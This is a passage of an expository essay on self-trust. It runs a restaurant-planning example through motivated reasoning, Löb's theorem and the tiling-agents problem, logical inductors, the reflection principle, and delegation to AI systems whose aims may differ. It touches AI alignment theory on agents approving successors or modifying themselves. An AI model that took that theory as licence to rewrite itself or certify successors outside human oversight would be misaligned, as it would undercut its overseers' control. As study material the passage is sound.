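The two sides came closer on what a rater should look at. Both thought it would help to see the reasoning behind a plan, since someone who sees only the finished plan, such as an instruction to make a certain DNA sequence and release it in a pond, can hardly tell whether the plan is safe. By the end of one exchange, a defender accepted that the advantage of instilled values was not obvious, though he still thought them more promising on balance.

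The critics' point about training is weaker when applied to a person, because a person has no designer to satisfy. The child who loves difficulty disappoints his mother, but not necessarily himself. A defender says that a child who likes mocha is not searching for ways to differ from a parent who likes latte. This report defines ruin by the values of the person making the plan, so wanting something their parents did not intend is not enough to ruin them.

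### Wide searches by honest people

One participant in the debate inferred from experience that people can be taken in by their own bad ideas. They regretted some past choices that they had once rated highly for reasons they no longer accept. They had also watched other people do obviously crazy things, and had seen people, themselves included, fall for propaganda. The participant reported that considering more plans makes them more likely to find an excellent and unusual one, but also more likely to do something really bad.

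This is one person's testimony, and regret does not show what caused a mistake. Some of those choices may have been honest errors unrelated to a wide search. But the examples suggest that people who don't want to fool themselves sometimes come across plans that look much better to them than they should.

The same participant asked whether someone who considers enough plans eventually becomes a mark-seeker. The defenders say no, because the search still serves some further aim. They seem right about the person's motive, but that motive gives little protection, because a wide enough search will probably turn up even a rare ruinous plan, whatever the person is looking for. A good motive helps only if it changes which plans the person considers, or how many. Otherwise, they have to get better at judging plans.

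### What better judgement is measured against

Another participant asked what "better" could mean here. If Dana relies on her judgement to tell which plans are good, it is not clear what she could check that judgement against.

This participant answered that a person is loyal to an ideal standard, which their judgement only approximates. Let *E*(*p*) be how good a plan *p* seems to them, and *U*(*p*) how good it is by the ideal standard. Let *s* be the policy of searching very widely and carrying out whichever plan has the highest *E*. The person cannot calculate *U*(*s*), but they can work out that some plans probably have a high *E* and a low *U*, and that *s* would tend to find them. So they expect *U*(*s*) to be low, and they reject the policy. They would also gladly replace *E* with another way of judging if they expected it to follow *U* more closely. This explains how someone can use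 their judgement to conclude that it has exploitable flaws, and why they would want to fix it.

People do not know what their ideal standard is. AI safety researchers often suggest that it is what a person would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. But someone who first met that idea in a blog post was presumably already trying to improve their judgement before they read it. They might also later decide the idea is bad, which would be odd if it had been their standard all along.

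The defenders think that a person does not need an ideal. In their view, people have many particular values, with nothing more fundamental underlying them. Someone who values learning can improve their judgement just by getting better at telling what will teach them something.

Another answer is to compare the person's foresight, meaning how good a plan seems beforehand, with their hindsight, meaning how good it seems once the results are in. A plan has fooled someone if it seemed much better in foresight than it does in hindsight. They may have misjudged the odds, like an investor who finds that a strategy was much more likely to lose a client's money than she had thought. Or they may have misjudged their own reaction, like someone who lets a friend talk them into trying coffee and finds it disgusting.

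Dana can use this standard on her past. If she compares what she expected of her last job and her last house move with how they turned out, she may find that she regularly overrates fresh starts. The standard helps much less with ruin, because by the time she has hindsight about the restaurant, she may already have lost the house. If she is dependent on stimulants by then, she may even approve of the plan in hindsight. To tell whether a plan ended in ruin, she would have to judge what she learns later by the values she holds now. She can learn some of this early by talking to people who have had to close a restaurant.

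### Motivated reasoning

The defenders concede that even the hard-working child can come to ruin. Suppose he learns from popular neuroscience that surgeons can treat certain conditions by operating on the brain. He concludes that he gets distracted partly because nobody has operated on his brain to make him more diligent. He asks a friend to operate, and the operation kills him.

The defenders answer that the child made a mistake but did not seek one out. That is true, but it means that wanting not to fool oneself protects a person only from errors they can foresee, and he did not know enough to foresee his. Dana's case is similar. She wants to work double shifts and the stimulants would help her do it, but whether she foresees their other effects depends largely on what she knows about the drug.

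Motivated reasoning is a more awkward concession for the defenders, because it means that an honest planner has something like an internal adversary after all. In their example, someone who wants luxury thinks of buying a gold laptop and dwells on how the purchase will stimulate the economy and so help other people. The plan came from their wish for luxury, but they justify it by appealing to their wish to help.

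This can happen without the person intending it. A person who wants the laptop will keep coming back to the idea and trying out justifications until one settles their last objection. They have then selected an argument for its effect on their other values, and it may have that effect because it is sound or because it exploits a weak point. A similar selection, among ventures instead of justifications, made the best of Dana's thirty estimates too high.

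The defenders expect this problem to disappear in an agent intelligent enough to work out a bargain among its values and satisfy them openly. Human intelligence is evidently not enough, since plenty of intelligent people buy the equivalent of the gold laptop, and the defenders have not shown how a more intelligent agent would reach such a bargain. Their theory is called shard theory because it treats each value as a "shard" that favours some plans over others. In *ricraz's shortform*, the AI researcher ricraz objects that its advocates are so determined to rebut the picture of a rational agent maximising one quantity that they neglect the most interesting question, how rational agents emerge from collections of shards. An advocate of the theory agrees in the same discussion that there is a substantial gap.

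Dana's best argument for the restaurant is that it would make her family more secure, because nobody can dismiss her from her own business. To find out which of her motives produced this argument, she can ask whether she would still act on it if it supported a different plan. The argument for the gold laptop fails this test, since someone who mainly wanted to help other people would give them the money. If Dana wants the restaurant for security, paying off part of her mortgage from her salary should appeal to her too, and borrowing 200,000 against the house should worry her. If the mortgage idea bores her, the argument probably came from her wish to leave the office.

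That would not make the argument false. Wanting to leave a job is a good reason to leave it, but Dana should count it openly. Suppose getting out of the office is worth 8,000 a year to her. By the corrected estimates, the restaurant would pay 1,000 a year less than her job and the bakery 2,000 more. With the 8,000 added, the restaurant is worth 7,000 a year more to her than staying, and the bakery 10,000 more. A job with another employer at her present salary would be worth 8,000 more, and she would not have to borrow to take it. She may well exaggerate the value of getting out, but the restaurant would still rank last of the three, because the exaggeration adds the same amount to each.

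## What a mind can prove about its own reasoning

Dana can question her motives one argument at a time, as with the claim that the restaurant would make her family secure. She might prefer to prove, once and for all, that whatever she concludes from careful reasoning is true. Logicians have studied whether an ideal reasoner could do this. It starts from fixed axioms, follows fixed rules without error, and knows enough arithmetic to reason about its own proofs, since every sentence and proof can be represented by a number. Unless its axioms contradict one another, such a reasoner cannot prove that all its proofs are correct.

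### Löb's theorem

This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let □P stand for "the system can prove P". The theorem states that

if the system proves □P → P, then it proves P.

The formula □P → P means that if the system can prove P, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove this formula only when it can prove P itself, although one would expect a sensible reasoner to accept the formula for every P, including claims it has no proof of.

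The argument relies on two abilities, and the system can prove that it has both. If it can prove a sentence, it can prove that it can prove that sentence. And if it can prove A and "if A, then B", it can prove B. Logicians can also construct sentences that refer to themselves. Suppose the system's language covers restaurants. Let P be "Dana's restaurant is safe", and let L be "If the system can prove L, then P."

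1. Suppose the system can prove L. It can then also prove that it can prove L.
2. L states that if the system can prove L, the restaurant is safe. Combining this with step 1, the system can prove that the restaurant is safe.
3. The system can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves that if it can prove L, it can prove that the restaurant is safe (□L → □P).
4. Now assume that the system also proves □P → P, its trust in its own proofs about the restaurant. It can then prove that if it can prove L, the restaurant is safe (□L → P).
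5. This is exactly what L states, so the system has proved L.
6. It can therefore prove that it can prove L, and by step 4 the restaurant is safe.

The proof uses no facts about the rent. It relies only on the system being able to prove that its conclusion is true if it is provable. The same steps would prove that the restaurant is unsafe, or that 0 = 1, if the system could prove the same thing about those claims. A system that could prove □P → P for every P could therefore prove anything.

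Since 0 does not equal 1, the statement "if I can prove that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to a claim that the system is consistent. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that Löb's theorem then gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a system that proves its own consistency also proves a contradiction. Such a proof would show that the system is inconsistent, which makes it worse than the merely useless answer of Reid's man who vouches for his own honesty.

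Löb's theorem can also help a reasoner. *Math for AI safety* describes two copies of a program playing a game in which each gains by betraying the other, although both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Each copy can read the other's code, and cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Although each copy's choice depends on the other's, both cooperate. To see why, let P be the statement "both cooperate". If P had a proof, each copy would find it and cooperate, so P would be true. The proof system can establish this from the code, without assuming that everything it proves is true. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove P, so each copy finds the proof it needs to cooperate.

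### Why a parent cannot approve its child

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff asked what Löb's theorem means for an agent that builds a successor or rewrites itself. They wanted each agent to be able to approve a successor like itself, which could approve another, and so on. The online entry *tiling agents* calls this "tiling", since the same pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

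Suppose a parent takes an action only if it can prove that the action is safe, and it considers building a child with the same axioms and the same rule. The parent can prove that the child will act only on a proof of safety. To approve the child, it must also prove that whatever the child proves safe really is safe. Because the two have the same axioms, the parent would be proving its own proofs of safety correct, and it can do that only for actions it can already prove safe. This limit, called the Löbian obstacle, prevents the parent from giving the child general permission to act.

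Yudkowsky and Herreshoff required the parent to judge the child without predicting its particular actions. This kind of reasoning is called Vingean reflection, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. A parent that worked out everything the child might do and proved each action safe would have done the child's thinking and would hardly need a child. People use Vingean reflection whenever they hire an expert or put off a decision until they know more.

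The obstacle arises even if the agent delegates only thinking. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, imagines a machine that may act once it has proved a certain sentence, and that builds an assistant to search for proofs. When the assistant reports success, the machine learns only that the sentence has a proof. It still has to get the proof and check every line, even though it knows that the assistant reasons exactly as it does and that the check will succeed. The machine has the same problem with its own work, because it may have a short proof that a proof exists when the proof itself is too long to write out. Dana would be in this position if she found a note in her own handwriting saying that she had read the lease and it was fine, but she could not act on the note until she had read the lease again.

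One can change the rules so that the machine may act on "I can prove P" as well as on P. Weaver shows that the machine may still be able to prove that it can prove every case of a rule, yet be unable to prove the rule itself. For example, it can prove that, for every number n, it can prove that n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1. If n doesn't encode one, a finite calculation will confirm this. If n does, the system is inconsistent and can prove anything. But the machine cannot prove that no number encodes such a proof, because that would prove its own consistency.

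A parent can approve a child with weaker axioms. Suppose level 0 is a basic system, level 1 adds the axiom that whatever level 0 proves is true, level 2 adds the same axiom about level 1, and so on. An agent at level 5 can approve a child at level 4, which can approve one at level 3, but an agent at level 0 cannot approve anyone. Starting higher only postpones this. Mathematicians can define levels above all the finite ones, but every descending sequence of levels still ends after finitely many steps.

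The descendants also get worse at mathematics. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones after each cut. The player eventually wins, however badly they play. Standard arithmetic can prove this for monsters of any particular height, but not for all heights at once. The next level up can prove it for all heights.

### What the ways round it cost

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to continue the line of agents forever without any agent falling below a set level. In one, each agent trusts the next on condition that a particular number does not encode a contradiction in some stronger system, such as standard set theory. But the agents then prove that set theory does contain a contradiction, which few mathematicians believe. In the other, each agent trusts the next as long as a counter that falls by one each generation has not reached zero. An outsider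 can suppose that the counter started as high as they like, but it's unclear what the number could mean to the agents.

Weaver's solution separates truth from assertibility, where a sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification. His reasoner may infer "P is assertible" from P, but has no general rule for inferring P from "P is assertible". It also doesn't assume that every statement about assertibility is either true or false. These restrictions allow it to prove that everything it proves is assertible. If it may act on assertible sentences as well as proved ones, it can act on its assistant's report, and on a rule when it knows that it could prove every case.

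The reasoner's approval of itself is still poor evidence that it is right, because a reasoner that starts from a bad assumption, as the miser did, can also approve of itself. Weaver proves that his system never endorses a false statement of arithmetic if its starting axioms are true. He also considers a consistent system with the false axiom that ordinary arithmetic contains a contradiction. That system proves that all its own theorems are assertible, but it also proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

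Weaver's method also works less well for a child that acts on its own, because the parent must first approve every judgement the child might make. He suggests letting the child think but not act, or limiting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite. Dana follows a similar rule if she lets herself plan at two in the morning but signs nothing until the afternoon. For a child that does act, Weaver needs another number of unspecified size, much like the counter.

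In *Working through a small tiling result*, James Payor has the agent prove that a proof of safety will exist later, instead of proving safety directly. This gets basic tiling to work, though he expects the method to be brittle. The method will satisfy someone who already trusts the agent's axioms, but the agent itself still can't infer that its successor is safe from the existence of the proof.

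In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) applies Löb's theorem to belief. Logicians often model an ideal believer as someone who never believes a contradiction and who, whenever they believe something, also believes that they believe it. This second property, positive introspection, takes the place of step 1 in Löb's argument. The ideal believer also believes whatever the logic proves, including "I do not believe any contradiction". That statement is equivalent to "if I believe a contradiction, it is true", so by Löb's theorem they believe a contradiction.

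Ahrenbach avoids this by dropping positive introspection. His believer can think that the restaurant is safe without believing that she thinks so, as long as she doesn't also believe that she fails to know it. This seems acceptable, since people are often wrong about what they believe. But Ahrenbach also keeps the principles that whatever she knows is true and that she knows whatever the logic proves, and he requires the logic to handle self-referential sentences. Together these lead to a contradiction even without positive introspection. Take the sentence "Dana does not know this sentence." If she knew it, it would be true, and so she would not know it. Therefore she does not know it. But that is the sentence itself, so the logic has proved it, which means she does know it. To escape this contradiction, called the knower paradox, Ahrenbach would have to weaken one of the principles or restrict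 self-reference.

### Trust in degrees

Proof is all or nothing, and so is the trust it can justify. A reasoner that gives each claim a probability can trust its later self to a degree, and Demski credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for this kind of reasoning. Some early work let the reasoner consult a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that can predict the output of any computation, including the reasoner's own. *seeking collaborators*, a description of a research project on tiling, objects that such predictions look impossible in our universe. Using the oracle also avoids the hard part of the problem, because it is easy to trust someone when you can predict everything they will do.

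In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues described a more realistic reasoner, the logical inductor. It assigns probabilities to mathematical claims it has not yet proved or refuted, and revises them as it calculates. The usual standard for probabilities is that nobody should be able to sell you a Dutch book, a set of bets that you would accept but together must lose you money. A thinker with limited time can't meet this standard, because a bookmaker who has done more of the mathematics can exploit them. Demski explains that a logical inductor only has to avoid the Dutch books that are easy to find.

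Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that this reasoner comes to trust its own later opinions. Roughly,

P_now(A, given that P_later(A) > *p*) ≳ *p*.

Here P_now and P_later are the logical inductor's present and later probabilities, and ≳ means "at least, or very nearly". If the inductor learned that after another year of calculation it would be more than 90 per cent sure of some conjecture, it would already be at least about 90 per cent sure, without seeing the calculation. This meets the requirement of Vingean reflection, because the inductor relies on reasoning it has not done yet.

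The result avoids the Löbian obstacle because it guarantees less than a proof would. A logical inductor can also remain uncertain about self-referential sentences. For example, its probability for the sentence "I am less than 50 per cent sure of this sentence" approaches 50 per cent, which avoids a contradiction.

The guarantee holds only in the long run, and the theorem gives no date by which the reasoner must be reliable. Demski notes that the reasoner's early beliefs can be almost anything. The theorem also assumes that the later self is the same reasoner after more thought, so it would not cover Dana after six months on stimulants.

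### From belief to action

A logical inductor forms beliefs but does not choose actions. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport examine when an agent that also acts will leave its later decisions alone. The agent trusts its later self if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify that self. It judges this by comparing expected utility, the average value of the possible results weighted by their probability, and does not have to prove anything about its later self.

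Dana could use the same test. Suppose, with invented figures, that she expects poor takings in March and will then have to close or carry on. The slump is equally likely to be temporary or permanent. Closing costs her 20,000 either way, while carrying on earns 10,000 if the slump is temporary and loses 60,000 if it is permanent. If she signs an agreement now that forces her to close, she loses 20,000. If she waits until March and can tell by then which kind of slump it is, she loses only 5,000 on average. Waiting is better if she would judge the slump correctly more than about 57 per cent of the time. She would fall short of that modest standard if she had become someone who carried on regardless.

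The theorems in *Understanding Trust* concern agents that follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action you would have wanted to commit to before you knew what situation you would face. In the standard example, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $10. On tails, it pays you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads. Once you see heads, paying just loses you $10. Before the toss, though, being someone who would pay is worth $45 on average. Most decision theories therefore recommend binding yourself in advance, because you can't trust yourself to pay later. An updateless agent would pay without binding itself.

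In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its whole policy at once, with a response for every situation. Demski and his co-authors assume that an agent's rewards depend only on what it does, not on how it reaches its decisions. Any policy that includes self-modification can then be matched by one that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this result unsatisfying because the agent does all its thinking when it chooses the policy, and so never has to trust a later decision.

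A more realistic version chooses each action as the need arises, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent presses a red or green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It wins $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it thinks its other press is more than two-thirds likely to be red, it presses red, although pressing green twice would pay more. Such an agent would have a reason to modify itself. One could assume that whenever a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each action in it also looks at least as good to the agent. But then the agent trusts itself only because the theorem assumes that it thinks well of its own decisions.

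The main theorem replaces that assumption with five others:

- Each self-modification fixes the agent's response to a single other situation, and cannot force further modifications.
- A self-modification is worth exactly as much as pretending to make it and then happening to respond in the way it would have forced.
- The agent knows that it will choose whatever it estimates to be best, though not which action that will be.
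- The later response that looks best by itself is also the best one to combine with the agent's best choice now.
- The agent values "whichever later response turns out to be best" at least as highly as it would value that response if it knew which one it was.

Suppose the agent could force its later self to make response X. By the second assumption, forcing X is worth the same as not interfering and the later self happening to choose X. The best response is worth at least as much as X, and by the remaining assumptions the agent expects its later self to do at least as well as the best response. So forcing X is never worth more than not interfering. The agent can conclude this without knowing what its later self will do, as Vingean reflection requires.

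Demski and his co-authors call their results sketches and acknowledge their weaknesses. They compare the last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. The limit on self-modification is also severe, and they expect some such limit to remain in better theorems, because an agent that changes itself permanently never observes all the consequences. Dana's stimulants could change her responses to almost everything, so they fall well outside what the theorem covers.

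*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens the chess assumption. If the agent undervalues its later choice by at most ε, self-modification can look better than leaving itself alone by at most ε, because the other steps in the argument do not magnify the error. The average error shrinks to zero as the agent learns, given further conditions either on how its choices affect one another or on how it explores. In the exploring version, the agent must keep trying every combination of its ordinary actions forever, though more and more rarely.

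That does little to rule out ruin, because an agent that has to try everything will try the ruinous options too, and an average that shrinks to zero can include a few enormous mistakes.

Other researchers have also lowered their aims. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period, instead of complete certification. One participant in the discussion of *seeking collaborators* has lost interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem. Instead of proving that every action is safe, they would rather show that a whole system is safe under reasonable assumptions and check what happens when those assumptions are slightly wrong.

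### What the theorems leave open

Löb's theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't stop anyone from checking a particular piece of reasoning. If a system has proved P, it can trivially prove "if I can prove P, then P is true". Dana can check as often as she likes that repayments on 200,000 at 7 per cent over twenty years come to about 1,551 a month. Similarly, Rice's theorem, which *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) also considers, rules out a single procedure that could tell, for every program, whether its behaviour has some given property, but programmers still verify particular programs.

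The theorem also gives Dana no reason to think her judgement is faulty, because even a flawless reasoner could not prove its own soundness. Such a proof would not have protected her from an out-of-date rent figure, because sound reasoning from a false premise can lead to a false conclusion.

It is also doubtful how far the theorem applies to people, who don't reason from one fixed set of axioms. They forget things, learn new ones, and hold contradictory beliefs without concluding that 0 = 1. By Löb's steps, someone who believed that all their beliefs were true should be led by the sentence "If I believe this sentence, then Father Christmas exists" to believe in Father Christmas. Real people find the sentence odd and don't change their beliefs. Ahrenbach is right that humans can think about such sentences, but they may not draw every conclusion that logically follows.

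The general guarantee would be false for any real person anyway, since everyone has reasoned carefully to a wrong conclusion. Any good reason for Dana to rely on her reasoning about the restaurant will depend on assumptions. Demski makes the same point about AI safety. Nobody can prove absolute safety without assumptions, but researchers can track what they assume and how it supports their conclusion. Dana's assumptions might include the current rent, a fixed interest rate, and takings that reach a certain level by the sixth month. They should also include the assumption that she is judging as well tonight as she usually does.

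## When to trust your present and later judgement

Dana cannot test whether she is judging well tonight without using her judgement. She might compare last year's forecasts with what happened, but she would have to read her diary, remember what she meant and decide which forecasts came true. A fault in her mind could affect any of these steps. Every test of a person's faculties uses those faculties, a problem philosophers call epistemic circularity. It arises even for someone who doesn't expect proof and only wants a good reason to rely on herself.

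### Why some self-trust is reasonable

William Alston defended self-trust on practical grounds, and he also thought that a circular test can succeed in a limited sense. If a woman's eyesight is in fact reliable, she can look at a hundred things, confirm by looking again that she saw each one correctly, and end up with a justified belief that her eyes are reliable. But a fortune-teller who checks her crystal ball by consulting it again can get an equally good record.

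Richard Foley holds that a person's opinions are rational if they would survive her own thorough criticism, and he too thinks nobody can have the further guarantee that sceptics ask for. Keith Lehrer compares self-trust to the keystone of an arch. If Dana accepts that she is worthy of her own trust, that is one of the opinions she trusts, so it and her other opinions support each other. Both think that some self-trust is unavoidable, because a person who trusted none of her faculties could not begin to examine them.

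A man who believes that his neighbours send him messages through the traffic lights can use the same defences. His beliefs survive his own criticism because he criticises them with the same faulty judgement. He thinks he is worthy of trust, and he takes each new message as confirmation. Foley accepts that someone can be rational in his sense and still be badly wrong. This is no reason for Dana to stop trusting herself, since she would need her judgement to decide what to do instead. But these defences give her only a starting point, and she needs evidence about how well she is thinking to distinguish her position from the deluded man's.

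### The pilot who may be short of oxygen

A pilot flying alone calculates that she has enough fuel to reach a distant airport, and checks the sum twice. She then notices that the cabin may have lost pressure. Lack of oxygen can impair people's arithmetic while they still feel clear-headed, so the sum may look right to her even if it is wrong. The possible loss of pressure is higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how well she is reasoning rather than about how much fuel she has. It should make her less confident in her answer.

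Suppose, with invented figures, that she gets 99 of every 100 such sums right with enough oxygen and 60 without it, and that the two conditions are equally likely. If she can't tell which condition she is in, she should be about 80 per cent confident that the sum is right. This doubt reduces the support the sum gave her, but it isn't evidence that the tank is empty.

Philosophers disagree about how far her confidence should fall if the sum is right. On the "right reasons" view, it should stay at 99 per cent, because the fuel gauge and the distance support her answer as strongly as before. On the "conciliationist" view, it should fall to 80 per cent, the same as for a pilot who made a mistake, because both pilots have the same reason to doubt themselves.

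The right-reasons view explains why good reasoning deserves some credit, but a pilot can't follow it when she most needs guidance. If she is short of oxygen, she will still think that her sum is right and that she may stay confident. The conciliationist view gives advice she can follow, though she must use a possibly impaired mind to estimate how impaired she is. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021), a formal study of when to adopt someone else's opinions, allows both answers and everything between them. Under its conditions for a trustworthy judge, a person who has reasoned well may give any weight to her original conclusion and the rest to the opinions of those who may have reasoned badly.

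The pilot can often act without settling this. If landing at a nearer runway would delay her by an hour, she should do it whether the chance of running out of fuel is 20 per cent or 1 per cent. Similarly, Dana can wait a day without first working out how far her lack of sleep should lower her confidence in the restaurant.

### The reflection principle

If Dana waits, she will have another opinion tomorrow, and another in March when she has seen the takings. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule, the reflection principle, that connects such later opinions to her present one:

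P_now(A, given that P_later(A) = *x*) = *x*.

If a person learns that she will later be 70 per cent sure of something, she should be 70 per cent sure of it now. If she doesn't know how sure she will be, she should average the possibilities, weighted by how likely each is. For example, if she is equally likely to be 80 or 40 per cent sure in March that her restaurant will survive, she should be 60 per cent sure today. If she knows that by breakfast she will probably think her plan is mad, she should already have doubts about it.

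The original argument for the principle is that anyone who breaks it will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees they lose money. Van Fraassen's *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (1995) illustrates this with a boy called Pierino, who thinks a block is worth three marbles but knows that next year he will think a marble is worth three blocks. He will trade three marbles for one block now and buy them back for nine blocks in a year, which leaves him eight blocks poorer.

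The same thing can happen with beliefs. Suppose Dana thinks there is an even chance that in March she will be 90 per cent sure a slump in takings is temporary. She expects the stimulants to make her overconfident, so she now thinks that even if she becomes that sure, the chance that the slump is temporary will be only 50 per cent. A bookmaker can exploit the difference between her present estimate of 50 per cent and her later one of 90 per cent.

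1. Today he pays her 50 for a ticket that obliges her to pay him 100 if the slump is temporary. They agree to cancel the sale unless she becomes 90 per cent sure that it is.
2. They also bet 20 at even odds on whether she will become that sure. Dana bets that she will.
3. If she does, she buys the ticket back for 90, which by then seems a fair price.

If Dana becomes 90 per cent sure, she loses 40 on the ticket and wins 20 on the side bet. If she doesn't, they cancel the ticket and she loses the side bet. She ends up 20 poorer either way, although every bet seemed fair when she made it.

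By 1995 van Fraassen had stopped relying on betting arguments, because they may assume too simple a theory of how people make decisions. He instead imagines a weather forecaster who says in the evening that the chance of rain is 50 per cent, although his own methods ensure that by morning he will put it below 20 per cent, whatever data come in overnight. The evening forecast is plainly defective, and we can see this without considering bets. Van Fraassen concludes that a person's present opinion should at least lie within the range of opinions they think they may come to have. This requirement is weaker than the earlier one, and it also covers people who don't think in exact percentages.

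### When the later self is the worse judge

Most philosophers nonetheless find the original reflection principle implausible, according to *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) collects the main counterexamples. In David Christensen's, a drug makes people 99 per cent sure that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you know you are about to take it, the principle tells you to be 99 per cent sure of this already. In William Talbott's, you are eating spaghetti and know that you will eventually forget tonight's dinner. You will remember only that you have spaghetti one night in ten, so you will be 10 per cent sure that you had it tonight. The principle therefore tells you to be only 10 per cent sure now, even though you can see that you are eating it.

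Van Fraassen reports that his critics' examples mostly resembled the story of Ulysses. Ulysses knew that the Sirens' song would make him want to steer towards them, so he had his crew tie him to the mast before he could hear it. He would have been foolish to conclude that approaching the Sirens was probably a good idea because he would soon think so.

In these examples, someone who rightly distrusts the drug can still lose to the bookmaker, so the betting argument still needs an answer. Christensen replies that a person's beliefs at different times need not agree, any more than two people's beliefs need to. Briggs thinks this goes too far, because nobody could plan without some agreement between their earlier and later selves.

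On Briggs's account, a sure loss can reveal either incoherence or mere self-doubt. Someone who is 50 per cent sure of rain, 20 per cent sure of snow and 90 per cent sure of one or the other is incoherent, and bets at those odds lose money whatever the weather. Dana's first two bets could make a profit, and they become a sure loss only because in March she will buy the ticket back at a price she now thinks too high. The loss shows that she expects to judge badly in March, and she may be right. She should avoid betting in March, but she need not adopt her March opinions today.

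*Diachronic Dutch book arguments* objects that Briggs's test sets too high a standard for coherence and so counts some cases of self-doubt as incoherence. If that is right, philosophers need another way to tell which betting arguments to accept. But the counterexamples don't depend on Briggs's test, because a plan to take the drug is clearly not evidence that you can fly.

### Correcting for the later self's errors

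Briggs keeps the reflection principle for people who are certain that whatever they later take as evidence will be true, and that they will respond to it as they now think they should. Dana should therefore defer to a later self who has learned something, but not to one whose judgement has become worse. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, takes the original principle to have always been about learning and other favourable changes.

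Hardly anyone can be certain of both, so Briggs adds a version for everyone else:

P_now(A, given that P_later(A) = *x*) = *x* − *D*ₓ.

Here *D*ₓ is how far you expect *x* to exceed the confidence that your later evidence will justify. Suppose you are 90 per cent sure that a magician knows how a coin has landed, and you know he is so persuasive that you will be certain of whatever he tells you. If he says heads, there is a 90 per cent chance that he knows, a 5 per cent chance that he guessed correctly and a 5 per cent chance that he guessed wrongly. Your later certainty will be 5 points too high, so you should treat it as 95 per cent. With the flying drug, the whole rise in your confidence is an error, so learning that you will feel sure should not change your present confidence.

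Dana can apply this to March. Suppose she thinks that if she is 90 per cent sure in March that the slump is temporary, there is a 75 per cent chance that the accounts will justify that confidence. Otherwise, the accounts will justify only 50 per cent, and the stimulants will have caused the rest. Her 90 per cent would then be 10 points too high on average, so she should treat it as 80 per cent.

The formula doesn't give the size of the correction, because it follows from the rules of probability alone. Dana still has to estimate the effect of the stimulants with tonight's judgement, but she can do this separately for each opinion she might hold in March. If stimulants make people overconfident, they are a likely explanation for great optimism and an unlikely one for gloom. Dana should therefore discount a later wish to carry on much more than a later wish to stop.

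It can also be hard to tell whether a change in judgement is learning or impairment. Briggs imagines an agnostic who is considering a university whose professors think people may choose what to believe. The agnostic expects to leave 90 per cent sure that God exists. Whether this should affect what she believes now depends on whether she thinks the course would make her more sensitive to real evidence, spoil her standards, or both. Six months of running a restaurant could teach Dana which slow months are harmless, or just get her used to losing money.

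Briggs does defend the reflection principle in one of the cases that critics raise against it. In Luc Bovens's example, a scientist at a small university thinks she has made a great discovery, but knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt theirs within three months, with good reason. She stands by her discovery because expecting evidence against it is different from having it. Briggs replies that if she really expects to get sound evidence and respond to it soundly, she should lower her confidence now. This seems right, because what usually happens to such discoveries is already evidence about hers. Similarly, if Dana is suddenly enthusiastic about opening a restaurant, and knows that most people with such an enthusiasm soon find good reasons to drop it, she needn't wait to find her own reasons before becoming less confident.

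### Letting the later self decide

You can benefit from someone else's judgement without matching their confidence exactly. Dorst and colleagues propose that you defer to an expert when you would prefer to let them make your decisions using their opinions instead of yours.

One reason for this proposal is that good judges may doubt themselves. Suppose Dana's sister is the best judge of restaurants in the family but is only 70 per cent sure that she is. If Dana learns this, she can't copy all of her sister's opinions, because she would then be only 70 per cent sure that her sister is the best judge. A popular amendment tells Dana to adopt the opinions her sister would have if she learned it too. But Dorst and colleagues show that this permits deference to an adviser who always gives 80 per cent to the wrong one of two outcomes. The amendment permits it because the adviser could work out the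 right answer once she learned that hers were the expert's opinions, but until then anyone who let her place their bets would lose every time.

Their own condition is "total trust". If Dana learned that her later self would estimate next year's takings at 300,000 or more, her own estimate should also become at least 300,000, and the same should hold for every other quantity and figure. They prove that this is equivalent to Dana preferring her later self's choice in every possible decision, and to her expecting her later self's estimates to be more accurate than her own on every reasonable measure.

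Many people deserve this much trust on one subject, though few deserve it on every subject. An example in the online essay *local trust* shows that even an overconfident adviser can be worth relying on. Dorst and colleagues give a similar case, which fits Dana's slump. Imagine four equally likely situations. In one, Dana will be certain in March that the slump is temporary, and in another, certain that it is permanent, and she will be right both times. In the other two she will be 60 per cent sure that it is temporary, when she should be 50 per cent sure, because it is temporary in only one of them. Even so, for any decision that depends only on whether the slump is temporary, she does at least as well by leaving the choice to her later self as by making it now, because the benefit of knowing the answer in two situations outweighs the harm from being slightly overconfident in the other two.

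Dana might therefore defer to her March self about takings, suppliers and which dishes sell, but not about whether the stimulants have affected her judgement.

### Accuracy, shared values and reach

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2026), Herrmann, Chari and colleagues ask when people should hand decisions to an AI system whose aims may differ from theirs. Their model also applies to a person who hands a decision to her later self. It compares delegates by their accuracy, by how far they share the delegator's values, and by their reach, meaning the options and situations open to them.

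Handing over every decision provably makes sense only under very strict conditions. You would have to agree with all of the delegate's preferences once you learned exactly what it believes and wants. Handing over one kind of decision can make sense with much less agreement.

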